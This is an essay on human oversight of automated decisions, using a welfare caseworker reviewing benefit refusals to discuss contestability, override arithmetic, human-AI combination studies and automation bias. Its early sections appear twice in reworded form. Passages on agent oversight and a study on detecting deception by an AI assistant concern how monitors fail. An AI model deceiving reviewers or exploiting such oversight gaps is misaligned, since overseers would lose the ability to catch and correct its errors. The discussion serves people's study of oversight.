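# When a person can contest a machine's decision: human oversight of AI and the limits of questioning its outputs

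## What it means to contest a machine's decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and identifies its main purpose as reducing risk. Many ethical guidelines call for human oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, in the hope that a person will notice and correct the machine's mistakes. That person is the reviewer, who checks an AI system's output or action and then accepts it, changes it or stops it. A doctor who reads a scan alongside a program's assessment is a reviewer, and so is a user who must approve a file's deletion before the software carries it out.

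Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office opens a claim for housing benefit. The office's system has compared the claimant's declared income with payroll records, matched her to a second job she didn't declare, and produced a refusal. The job belongs to another woman with the same name, but the refusal will take effect once the caseworker signs it.

The caseworker can do five things that are easily confused. He can read the output, which says the claim is refused because of undeclared income. He can question it by opening the payroll record or asking the system for its grounds, neither of which changes the claim. He can contest it, which means challenging it on stated grounds with a real chance of changing the outcome. For instance, he writes that the payroll record carries a different date of birth, and someone has to respond. He can override it, either by replacing the refusal with an award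 or by discarding it and deciding the claim himself. Or he can halt the system, so that it issues no more refusals until someone has examined how it matches names.

In practice, a person may be able to do one of these acts but not another. A caseworker with a bad feeling about a file can override the decision without being able to state any grounds. A trainee may have excellent grounds but no power to override, because only the supervisor has that. Halting the system addresses errors that affect many cases. If the name matching is broken, overriding one claimant's refusal does not prevent the same error in later cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions, has separate questions on whether operators can override single decisions and whether they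 have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. The signature on a refusal does not prove that the caseworker did more than read it, or even that he read it.

### What counts as grounds

Contesting is the only one of the five acts that needs an argument. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the clearest account of what that argument can rest on. The paper is about people subject to a decision, but a reviewer can use the same grounds. It first distinguishes contesting, which starts from the suspicion that the current decision is wrong, from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse accepts the decision as correct and tells the person what to change to get a different one next time, such as earning less or paying off a loan.

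In their formal set-up, y is the fact the office cares about but can't observe directly, with y = 1 if the claimant is entitled. The true facts about her that the system takes into account are x, the probability that she is entitled given those facts is p(x), and the threshold above which the office has chosen to pay is τ. On that information, the correct decision is to pay if p(x) > τ. But the office has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts as somebody recorded them, x̃, so it pays if p̂(x̃) > τ. An error could be in any of three places.

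- The recorded facts may be false, so that x̃ differs from x. The namesake's job is an error of this kind. If the corrected record would flip the decision, the office can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on the model it relies on.
- The model may be off. Nobody can see p, but the office can train several models that are equally good by every test it has and compare their answers. Say that seven out of ten refuse this claimant and three would pay her. Whichever answer is correct, a model picked at random from the ten is wrong about her at least three times in ten.
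- The system may have left something out. A decision can be correct given x and still fall once the office considers evidence that x has no field for, such as a hardship that no database records.

The second ground won't always be available, because training a family of models costs money and many benefit systems are just fixed rules, with no equally good alternative models to compare. All three grounds also take the office's own standards as given. Someone who thinks the income limit itself is unjust, or that the office tolerates too many wrongful refusals, needs a different argument, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out.

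### The reviewer inside and the claimant outside

The claimant can also contest the decision once she receives the letter. She and the caseworker each have evidence the other lacks. She knows that she has no second job, but probably doesn't know that a payroll record lists one. The caseworker can check the record but knows nothing about her life beyond the file.

An outside challenge therefore needs things that the caseworker can take for granted. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says people must know that they can contest a decision and how to do it. It also says an impartial body with guaranteed access to the record must reconsider the case on a fixed timetable, and an explanation and a remedy must follow. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg likewise distinguishes this process from the caseworker's review. She lists a human examination after someone contests an output separately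 from approving outputs, monitoring the system, correcting its results and pressing the stop button. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise her talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

The caseworker's involvement makes the claimant's position harder in one respect. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that where a human has the final say, the affected person also has to understand how that human used the machine's recommendation. Here, the claimant has to find out whether the caseworker compared the dates of birth or signed because the system is usually right. If the caseworker accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it (a habit known as automation bias), the decision was in effect automated, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*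 (2025), even though a human signed it.

Still, an appeal is a poor substitute for internal review by a caseworker. It begins after the refusal has taken effect, when the rent may already be overdue, and the claimant needs the time and confidence to bring it. Only the caseworker can correct the error before it harms the claimant.

### Four conditions for a review that works

According to Sterz and colleagues, the caseworker's review is effective in reducing the risk of a wrongful refusal if and only if he has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

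**Causal power** means that the reviewer can make a difference that matters. How much power the reviewer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that someone can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", which only looks like influence, doesn't count. Suppose the caseworker finds the wrong date of birth and presses a button marked "disagree", but this only files a comment that nobody reads, and the refusal goes out as scheduled. An override that takes him forty minutes of paperwork is unattractive, but it is a real option.

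**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. The reviewer needs a working idea of what the system does, where it can fail, how he can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. He doesn't need perfect knowledge. But if the screen shows only "undeclared income", without the payroll record behind it, he can't see the mismatch however diligent he is. The condition also fails if he spots the mismatch but doesn't know he is allowed to override the decision.

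**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any course of action open to him and carry it through. Alcohol, drugs and severe lack of sleep remove it, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't help drifting off. After a long afternoon of correct refusals, the caseworker may look at the date of birth without taking it in. Acting quickly doesn't in itself rule out self-control. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex, just before a robot arm strikes a colleague, still counts as having it.

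**Fitting intentions** means that the reviewer is trying to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. The extreme failure is malice, as when a racist who oversees a university admissions system overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between roles are a less extreme problem but, I would guess, a more likely one for the office.

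## What it means to contest a machine's decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and gives reducing risk as its main purpose. Many ethical guidelines call for human oversight, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, in the hope that a person will notice and correct the machine's errors. The reviewer is the person who checks an AI system's output or action and then accepts, changes or stops it. A doctor who reads a scan alongside a program's verdict is a reviewer, and so is an ordinary user whose software asks permission before it deletes a file.

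Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office opens a claim for housing benefit. The office's system has compared the claimant's declared income with payroll records, matched her to a second job she never mentioned, and produced a refusal that takes effect once the caseworker signs it. But the second job belongs to another woman with the same name. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a conflict between recorded and declared income as an example of what an automated welfare system should hand to a human. A better system would have passed the claim to the caseworker undecided instead of producing a refusal.

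The caseworker can do five things that are easily confused. He can read the output, which is a refusal on the ground of undeclared income. He can question it by opening the payroll record or asking the system for its grounds, neither of which changes anything about the claim. He can contest it, which means challenging it on stated grounds with a real chance of changing the outcome. For instance, he writes that the payroll record carries a different date of birth, and someone has to answer that. He can override it, either by replacing the refusal with an award or by discarding it and deciding the claim himself. Or he can halt the system, so that it issues no more refusals until someone has examined how it matches names.

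In practice, these acts don't always occur together. A caseworker with a bad feeling about a file can override the decision without any grounds he could state. A trainee may have excellent grounds for overriding it but no power to do so, because only the supervisor has that power. Halting the system also addresses a different kind of error from overriding a decision. If the name matching is broken, overriding the decision for this one claimant does nothing for the next hundred. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions, has separate items for overriding the system's decisions and for "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. A caseworker can also sign the refusal after doing nothing but reading, and perhaps without even reading.

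### What counts as grounds

Contesting is the only one of the five acts that needs an argument. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what such an argument can rest on. They write about the person subject to a decision, but a reviewer can use the same grounds. They distinguish contesting from what computer scientists call recourse, which means treating the decision as correct and telling the person what to change, such as paying off a loan, to get a different one. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it is wrong as it stands.

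In their formal set-up, y is the fact the office cares about and can't observe directly, with y = 1 if the claimant is entitled. The true facts about her that the system takes into account are x, the probability that she is entitled given those facts is p(x), and the threshold above which the office has chosen to pay is τ. Given that information, the correct decision is to pay if p(x) > τ. But the office may have neither p nor x. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts as somebody recorded them, x̃, so it pays if p̂(x̃) > τ. There are therefore three places to look for an error.

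- The recorded facts may be false, so that x̃ differs from x. The namesake's job is an error of this kind. If the corrected record would flip the decision, the office can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on the model it relies on.
- The model may be off. Nobody can see p, but the office can train several models that have an equal claim to be right and compare their answers. Say that seven out of ten refuse this claimant and three would pay her. Whichever answer is correct, a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
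- The system may have left something out. A decision can be correct given x and still fall once the office considers evidence that x has no field for, such as a hardship that no database records.

Comparing models won't always be possible. Training several models costs money, and some automated systems are fixed rules with no equally good alternatives to compare. All three grounds also take the office's own standards as given. Someone who thinks the income limit itself is unjust, or that the office tolerates too many wrongful refusals, needs a different argument, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside.

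### The reviewer inside and the claimant outside

The claimant can also contest the decision from outside, once the letter arrives. She and the caseworker have different evidence. She knows she has no second job, but probably doesn't know that a payroll record lists one. The caseworker can look at the record, but he knows nothing about her life beyond the file.

Someone challenging a decision from outside therefore needs things that the caseworker can take for granted. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that people must know that they can contest a decision and how to do so. An impartial body with guaranteed access to the record must then reconsider the case on a fixed timetable, and an explanation and a remedy must follow. This procedure is separate from the caseworker's review. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar, made the same distinction in a talk at a 2025 research seminar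 at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which is summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. She listed human examination of an output after someone contests it separately from approving outputs, monitoring the system, correcting its results and pressing the stop button.

The caseworker's involvement makes the claimant's position harder in one respect. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that where a human has the final say, the affected person also has to understand how that human used the machine's recommendation. The claimant would need to know, for example, whether the caseworker compared the dates of birth or signed because the system is usually right. If he accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the EDPS regards the decision as equivalent to an automated one, even though he signed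 it.

Still, an appeal is a poor substitute for review by a caseworker, who can correct an error before it harms the claimant. An appeal begins after the refusal has taken effect, when the rent may already be overdue, and it depends on the claimant having the time and confidence to bring it.

### Four conditions for a review that works

According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight by someone in the caseworker's position is effective at reducing risk if and only if he meets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

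**Causal power** means that the reviewer can make a difference that matters. How much power that takes depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that someone can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", which only looks like influence, doesn't count. For example, the caseworker's "disagree" button is a pseudo-option if he presses it to report the wrong date of birth, but nobody reads his comment and the claimant's refusal goes out as scheduled. An override that requires forty minutes of paperwork is unattractive, but it is still a real option.

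**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. The reviewer needs a working, though not perfect, understanding of what the system is doing, where it can fail, how he can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. If the screen shows only the words "undeclared income", without the payroll record behind them, he can't see the mismatch however diligent he is. He also lacks epistemic access if he spots the mismatch but doesn't know that he may override the system.

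**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't help drifting off. The caseworker may overlook the date of birth at the end of a long afternoon of correct refusals. Acting quickly doesn't by itself rule out self-control. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, still counts as having it.

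**Fitting intentions** means that the reviewer is trying to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. The extreme failure is malice, as when a racist oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between roles are probably far more common. If the office judges the caseworker by how many files he clears, stopping to check a payroll record counts against him. Having to justify his decisions may make him more careful, but if he has to file a report whenever he overrides the system but not when he agrees with it, he may sign a refusal that he doubts.

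Competence is not on the list, even though reviewers are typically experts in the field concerned or people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Sterz and colleagues agree that an incompetent reviewer is unlikely to be effective, but they leave competence out because it works through the other conditions. A competent caseworker is more likely to know what he needs to know, control himself and use his powers well.

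They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer is effective when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, the caseworker whose "disagree" button does nothing is not morally responsible for the wrongful refusal, even though his name is on it. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that blame for a failure sometimes shifts from the designers or the organisation to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat.

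The account's weak point is its reliance on the vague words "sufficient" and "fitting". It defines sufficient knowledge as enough to achieve the aims of the review, which comes close to saying that a review works when the reviewer knows enough for it to work. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but leave open how effective a review must be in a given setting. An office therefore can't use the four conditions to show that its review is good enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a review failed, because different failures need different repairs. If the reviewer's button is disconnected, the office has to fix it, since training won't help. If the screen hides a payroll record, the office has to make the record visible, even if the button works.

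### From one reviewer to several

The Dagstuhl report adopts the four conditions as its account of effective oversight. This is only partly independent support, because four of the six people in the working group on definitions had co-written the 2024 paper. The summary of one talk lists only three conditions, apparently including self-control in "control and power". The working group added that human oversight is the last layer of protection against risk, depends on the other safeguards around it, and can be shared among several people. It classed training, good design and organisational support as things that make oversight possible, not as oversight itself.

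Gaube and colleagues developed the seminar's results into a framework with at least three layers. In real-time oversight, somebody corrects single outputs before they do harm, which is the caseworker's job. Systemic oversight involves examining many outputs together. An analyst might see that wrongful refusals cluster among people with common surnames and have the matching rebuilt. Compliance oversight involves enforcing legal and contractual obligations. People working in one layer can also call on those in another, so a caseworker who can't repair the matching himself can flag it to somebody who can.

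Spreading the work creates a difficulty for the original definition, which is about one person. The analyst may understand the fault but have no authority over claims, while the caseworker has that authority but doesn't know about the fault. Neither is then an effective reviewer, and the refusals continue until the analyst tells the caseworker. Sterz and colleagues allow that several people can share responsibility. For simplicity, they leave out the responsibility of a group as such, but they say others could adapt the definition to include it.

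### A score, a text, an agent

So far the machine has produced only a refusal and a reason for it. The four conditions get harder to meet as the output gets larger.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text on request. Suppose the office uses one to summarise each file and draft the letter of refusal. The caseworker now has two pages to check, and every sentence is a separate claim about the claimant or the rules. Comparing the summary with the file line by line will catch a false statement, but it may miss a document that the summary leaves out. To check for omissions, he has to read the whole file himself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The drafts can also arrive faster than he can read them. Sterz and colleagues mention one remedy, a tool that selects which outputs a person should look at, but errors in the outputs it doesn't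 select would then go unreviewed.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools. In the welfare office, an agent might look up the payroll record, amend the claim, stop the current payment, send the letter and close the file. The caseworker has to judge the whole sequence, in which the first step is wrong but each later step is reasonable given the one before. Timing then matters as much as knowledge. If he sees the actions only afterwards, the office can restart the payment and send an apology, but it can't undo an eviction. If he can in principle step in while the agent works, he still needs enough time to do so. Sterz and colleagues point out that a human may have no causal power at all if an override is available for only a split second.

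Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight of the kind they mainly describe may be infeasible when several agents act on one another's results, and that such systems might also need limits that developers build in before deployment. Halting also gets more complicated. One of the Dagstuhl working groups, discussing software that matches applicants to jobs, found it hard to define a "safe state" for a system that doesn't operate in real time. The benefit office has the same problem, because an agent that stops halfway through the claim may leave the claimant with no payment and no letter that she could appeal against.

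## When a reviewer's overrides help and when they do harm

A caseworker who can override a machine's refusal of a claim can correct a wrongful refusal, but he can also award a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it. Whether his review improves the office's decisions depends on how often the machine is wrong, and on how often he overrides its wrong refusals and its correct ones.

### Repairs and damage

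Suppose that every case has one right answer, and that the reviewer's job is to find the outputs that differ from it. Four quantities determine what his review does to accuracy:

- e is the machine's error rate.
- h is the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that he overrides.
- c is the share of those caught errors that he replaces with the right answer.
- f is the false override rate, the share of right outputs that he wrongly overrides.

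A case gets better only if the machine got it wrong, the reviewer overrode it and his replacement was right. That happens in a share e·h·c of all cases. A case gets worse if the machine got it right, as it does in a share 1 − e of cases, and the reviewer overrode it anyway. His answer must then be wrong, because he has thrown out the only right one. Nothing else changes the accuracy, since an error that he misses stays an error, and so does an error that he replaces with a different one. Therefore:

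change in accuracy = e·h·c − (1 − e)·f

On a yes-or-no decision, c is always 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. It drops when there are more possible answers. For example, the caseworker may see that an award is too low but miscalculate the correct amount.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions by a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. He catches 60% of its errors, corrects 80% of those he catches, and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. He therefore fixes 48 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 correct outputs. The office gains three correct decisions, and accuracy rises from 90% to 90.3%.

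Suppose the office then buys a better system, which is wrong only 2% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the same reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors and repairs about 10, but spoils 49 of the 980 right outputs. The net loss is about 39 cases, and accuracy falls from 98% to about 94%. He is as careful as before, but he now has fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil. To break even, he would need an f below about 1%. Even if he repaired all 20 errors, an f of 5% would still leave the office 29 cases worse off.

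In general, review raises accuracy only if h·c/f is larger than (1 − e)/e, the number of right outputs for each wrong one. This reviewer's ratio is 9.6. That is enough when the machine errs in 10% of cases, where he needs more than 9, but not when it errs in 2%, where he needs more than 49, or in 1%, where he needs more than 99. The example is artificial because it holds h and f fixed while the machine improves. A reviewer who knows that the machine is rarely wrong may override it less, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

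A false override rate of 5% isn't a harsh assumption, though. In the experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), some participants tried to tell deception from truth with help from a model that was right about 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned at least about 15% of the model's correct judgments, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

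In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, uses an imaginary hospital tool called DocBot to show why harmful overrides are hard to avoid. DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the doctors who check it would get 80% right by themselves. A doctor who overrides DocBot whenever her independent diagnosis differs will lower the hospital's accuracy to 80%. To improve on DocBot, she has to know which of her disagreements to act on. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations introduce such systems to make up for human imperfections, and then appoint the same humans to oversee them.

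### When some mistakes cost more

So far, I have treated all mistakes as equally harmful. Let A be the harm the reviewer prevents by correcting a machine error, and B the harm he causes by making a correct output wrong. Leaving aside the cost of his time, he is worth having if e·h·c·A is larger than (1 − e)·f·B. For the 2% system, this means 9.6 × A must be larger than 49 × B. A reviewer who lowers accuracy by four percentage points is therefore still worth having if a machine error does more than about five times as much harm as one of his own.

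That could easily be true of refusals in a benefit office. A wrongful refusal can make a family lose its home, whereas a wrongful award costs the office money, some of which it may recover. Suppose the office counts a wrongful refusal as ten units of harm and a wrongful award as one. Over 1,000 refusals, the reviewer prevents 96 units of harm and causes 49. If he checks 1,000 awards instead, with the same rates, each error he corrects counts as one unit and each error he introduces counts as ten, so he prevents about 10 units and causes 490. On these figures the office should have him check the refusals but not the awards. Even for refusals, the net benefit is only 47 units per 1,000 files, so checking is worthwhile only if his time on each file costs less than about a twentieth of a wrongful award.

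Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make a similar point about radiology and bail, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. They think it may be worth including people there even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided the people reduce the number of those rare errors. The hit rate, h, doesn't measure this separately, because it is an average over all kinds of error. A caseworker could reach a 60% hit rate by catching wrong postcodes and still miss every error involving a namesake.

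### Sensitivity and threshold

If a reviewer who spoils too many right outputs overrides less often, he will spoil fewer of them but also let through some errors that he used to catch. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that affect a reviewer's results: his sensitivity, meaning how well he can detect errors, and his response bias, meaning how readily he reports an error given the evidence he perceives.

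The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. A mismatched date of birth is strong evidence, while an unfamiliar employer is weak evidence. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, and he overrides whenever the evidence passes his threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the averages of the two groups. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both, then:

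d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. In the table, only his threshold changes, while his sensitivity and c stay fixed. The last column counts a machine error as ten times as harmful as a spoiled output.

| False override rate | Hit rate | Net cases gained per 1,000, e = 10% | Net cases gained per 1,000, e = 2% | Net harm prevented per 1,000, e = 2% |
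|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | +3 | −39 | +47 |
| 1% | 33% | +18 | −4 | +44 |
| 0.1% | 12% | +8 | +1 | +18 |

With the 2% system, the reviewer improves accuracy only at the setting where he overrides about three outputs in a thousand, and the office then gains about one correct decision. If wrongful refusals count tenfold, that setting is the worst of the three. Judging whether a reviewer overrides too much therefore requires knowing the machine's error rate and how serious each kind of mistake is. Higher sensitivity would improve every figure in the table, but telling the reviewer to be stricter or more lenient doesn't increase it.

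Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how much evidence a reviewer requires. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that seeing a system's recommendation affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and therefore which errors the analyst makes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends scoring people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. In one of its three studies, participants who read a language model's explanations often agreed with correct predictions but recovered least often from incorrect ones. Participants who saw predicted probabilities recovered most often. The differences weren't statistically significant, so they are weak evidence for either format, but they illustrate why separate scores are needed.

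Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too, which makes the rates harder to define. Suppose the office refuses lone parents more often than couples. Some of those refusals are errors if the standard is equal refusal rates, but they may all be correct if the standard is the same treatment for the same income. Until the office chooses a standard, h and f have no values. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the various definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so the office has to give up some to meet others. A gap in refusal rates also isn't visible in any single file, so a caseworker who sees one file at a time has almost no sensitivity to it.

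### People and AI together, against either alone

Few offices know their reviewers' hit rates, which they could measure only by testing the reviewers on cases with known answers. Many experiments take coarser measurements of how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. Vaccaro and colleagues combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Every experiment had to measure all three kinds of performance. To compare tasks with different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

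On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly the caseworker's position.

The result depended on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI misclassified 27 of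 every 100 bird pictures, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. That fits the two examples, but they can't test this hypothesis with their data. The average also doesn't predict what will happen in a particular office, because results varied enormously between experiments and about 85% of them came from choices among fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

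Most of the systems in that collection were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents find and screen the papers, extract the numbers, and add new studies as they appear. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies still don't measure the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers.

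The gain that the earlier analysis found where the human was stronger than the AI looks weaker in the new data. In the earlier collection, people with AI beat people alone by a comfortable margin on these tasks, and so also beat the better of the two. In *AutoAnalysis*, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone only where the AI was stronger. This comparison is exploratory, and the new collection includes many tasks that have little to do with review. The two analyses also share their authors and statistical model, and the authors checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each step. Still, almost none of the underlying studies overlap, so the repeated finding that people with AI fall short of the better of the two is hard to dismiss as an accident of the older systems.

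Averages over people also hide differences between them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes another study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. If a court could identify those judges in advance, it would have good reason to treat their overrides differently from their colleagues'.

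### Choosing who answers

If people and machines make different mistakes, an organisation could send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long documents and detecting deception by an AI assistant. OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer was taken as final. More than 420 people recruited online, none chosen for expertise, also answered questions, with at least three people answering each one.

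On the 952 questions in the main test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. Xu and colleagues then chose between the two answers using each side's stated confidence, after adjusting it to match how often such answers were right. The best version of this method was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The study was far too small to show that a gain of this size is real.

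The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by only about nine percentage points. The method missed nearly all of that gain because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

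Xu and colleagues found that participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. This rate is c in the formula, and it is far below the 80% in the worked example. On hard questions, noticing that the machine is wrong may be easier than finding the right answer.

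Another method split each question into parts, gave people the parts on which the model was unsure, and had the model assemble the final answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which gives some reason to expect this method to work. Xu and colleagues saw gains of 10 to 25 points on three of their sources, though from very small numbers of questions. On the deception questions, the method got every answer wrong. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but never made a separate part for whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to catch errors on that point.

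Xu and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts might have done much better than these participants. Other models may make different mistakes, but a stronger model would probably leave reviewers even fewer errors to correct, as happens when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A defender of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum quote it, oversight aims to prevent or minimise "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The weights A and B can account for much of that, since an office can count a violated right as far worse than an overpayment. But they leave out other purposes. The claimant may want somebody who can explain the refusal, listen to her and answer for the decision, even if the refusal is correct. An office could reasonably accept a few more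 mistakes to provide that.

The reply is good, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who can't do those things either. In-Mind illustrates this with DocBot. If the doctor doesn't understand a diagnosis, her presence doesn't make it more transparent, and if she has no authority to change it, her presence gives the patient no way to contest it. Her involvement may still make patients trust the diagnosis more. The article reports strong evidence that involving a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but much less evidence that it reduces the risks. An organisation can therefore gain public confidence from human review even when the review doesn't correct any errors.

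These purposes don't require frequent overrides either. The caseworker can explain a refusal and hear the claimant out without replacing the machine's answer every time he would have decided differently. An office that wants him to do both could let him override only on stated grounds, such as a mismatched date of birth, and not on a bad feeling. By itself, this rule would only raise his threshold for overriding, so he would overturn fewer correct refusals but leave more wrongful ones in place. It would improve his sensitivity to the difference between them only if looking for grounds made him open the payroll record.

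## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A conscientious caseworker may sign the refusal without opening the payroll record that would reveal the namesake, even though it is one click away. This is automation bias, which also includes failing to notice what the machine missed. In experiments from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked people to monitor simulated flights, giving some of them an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its wrong instructions although reliable instruments contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information".

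In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, in which an operator who has other work to do monitors a reliable machine too little. They traced both to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to a machine that seems to be doing well. On this account, the caseworker may neglect the payroll record because they are busy with other work.

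### Following the machine and missing what it missed

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The caseworker makes this error if he signs the refusal with the wrong date of birth in the file. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. The caseworker makes this error if the system proposes a standard award without flagging a doctor's letter that entitles the claimant to more, and he doesn't look for one.

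*Black Box Warning* gives a medical example of commission. In one study, clinicians accepted a program's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Omission errors are harder to prevent. A wrong refusal comes with a stated reason, such as "undeclared income", so the caseworker knows which record to open. When the system has overlooked something, he has no such lead. In most of the experiments below, researchers give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it, so the results measure commission errors and reveal little about omission.

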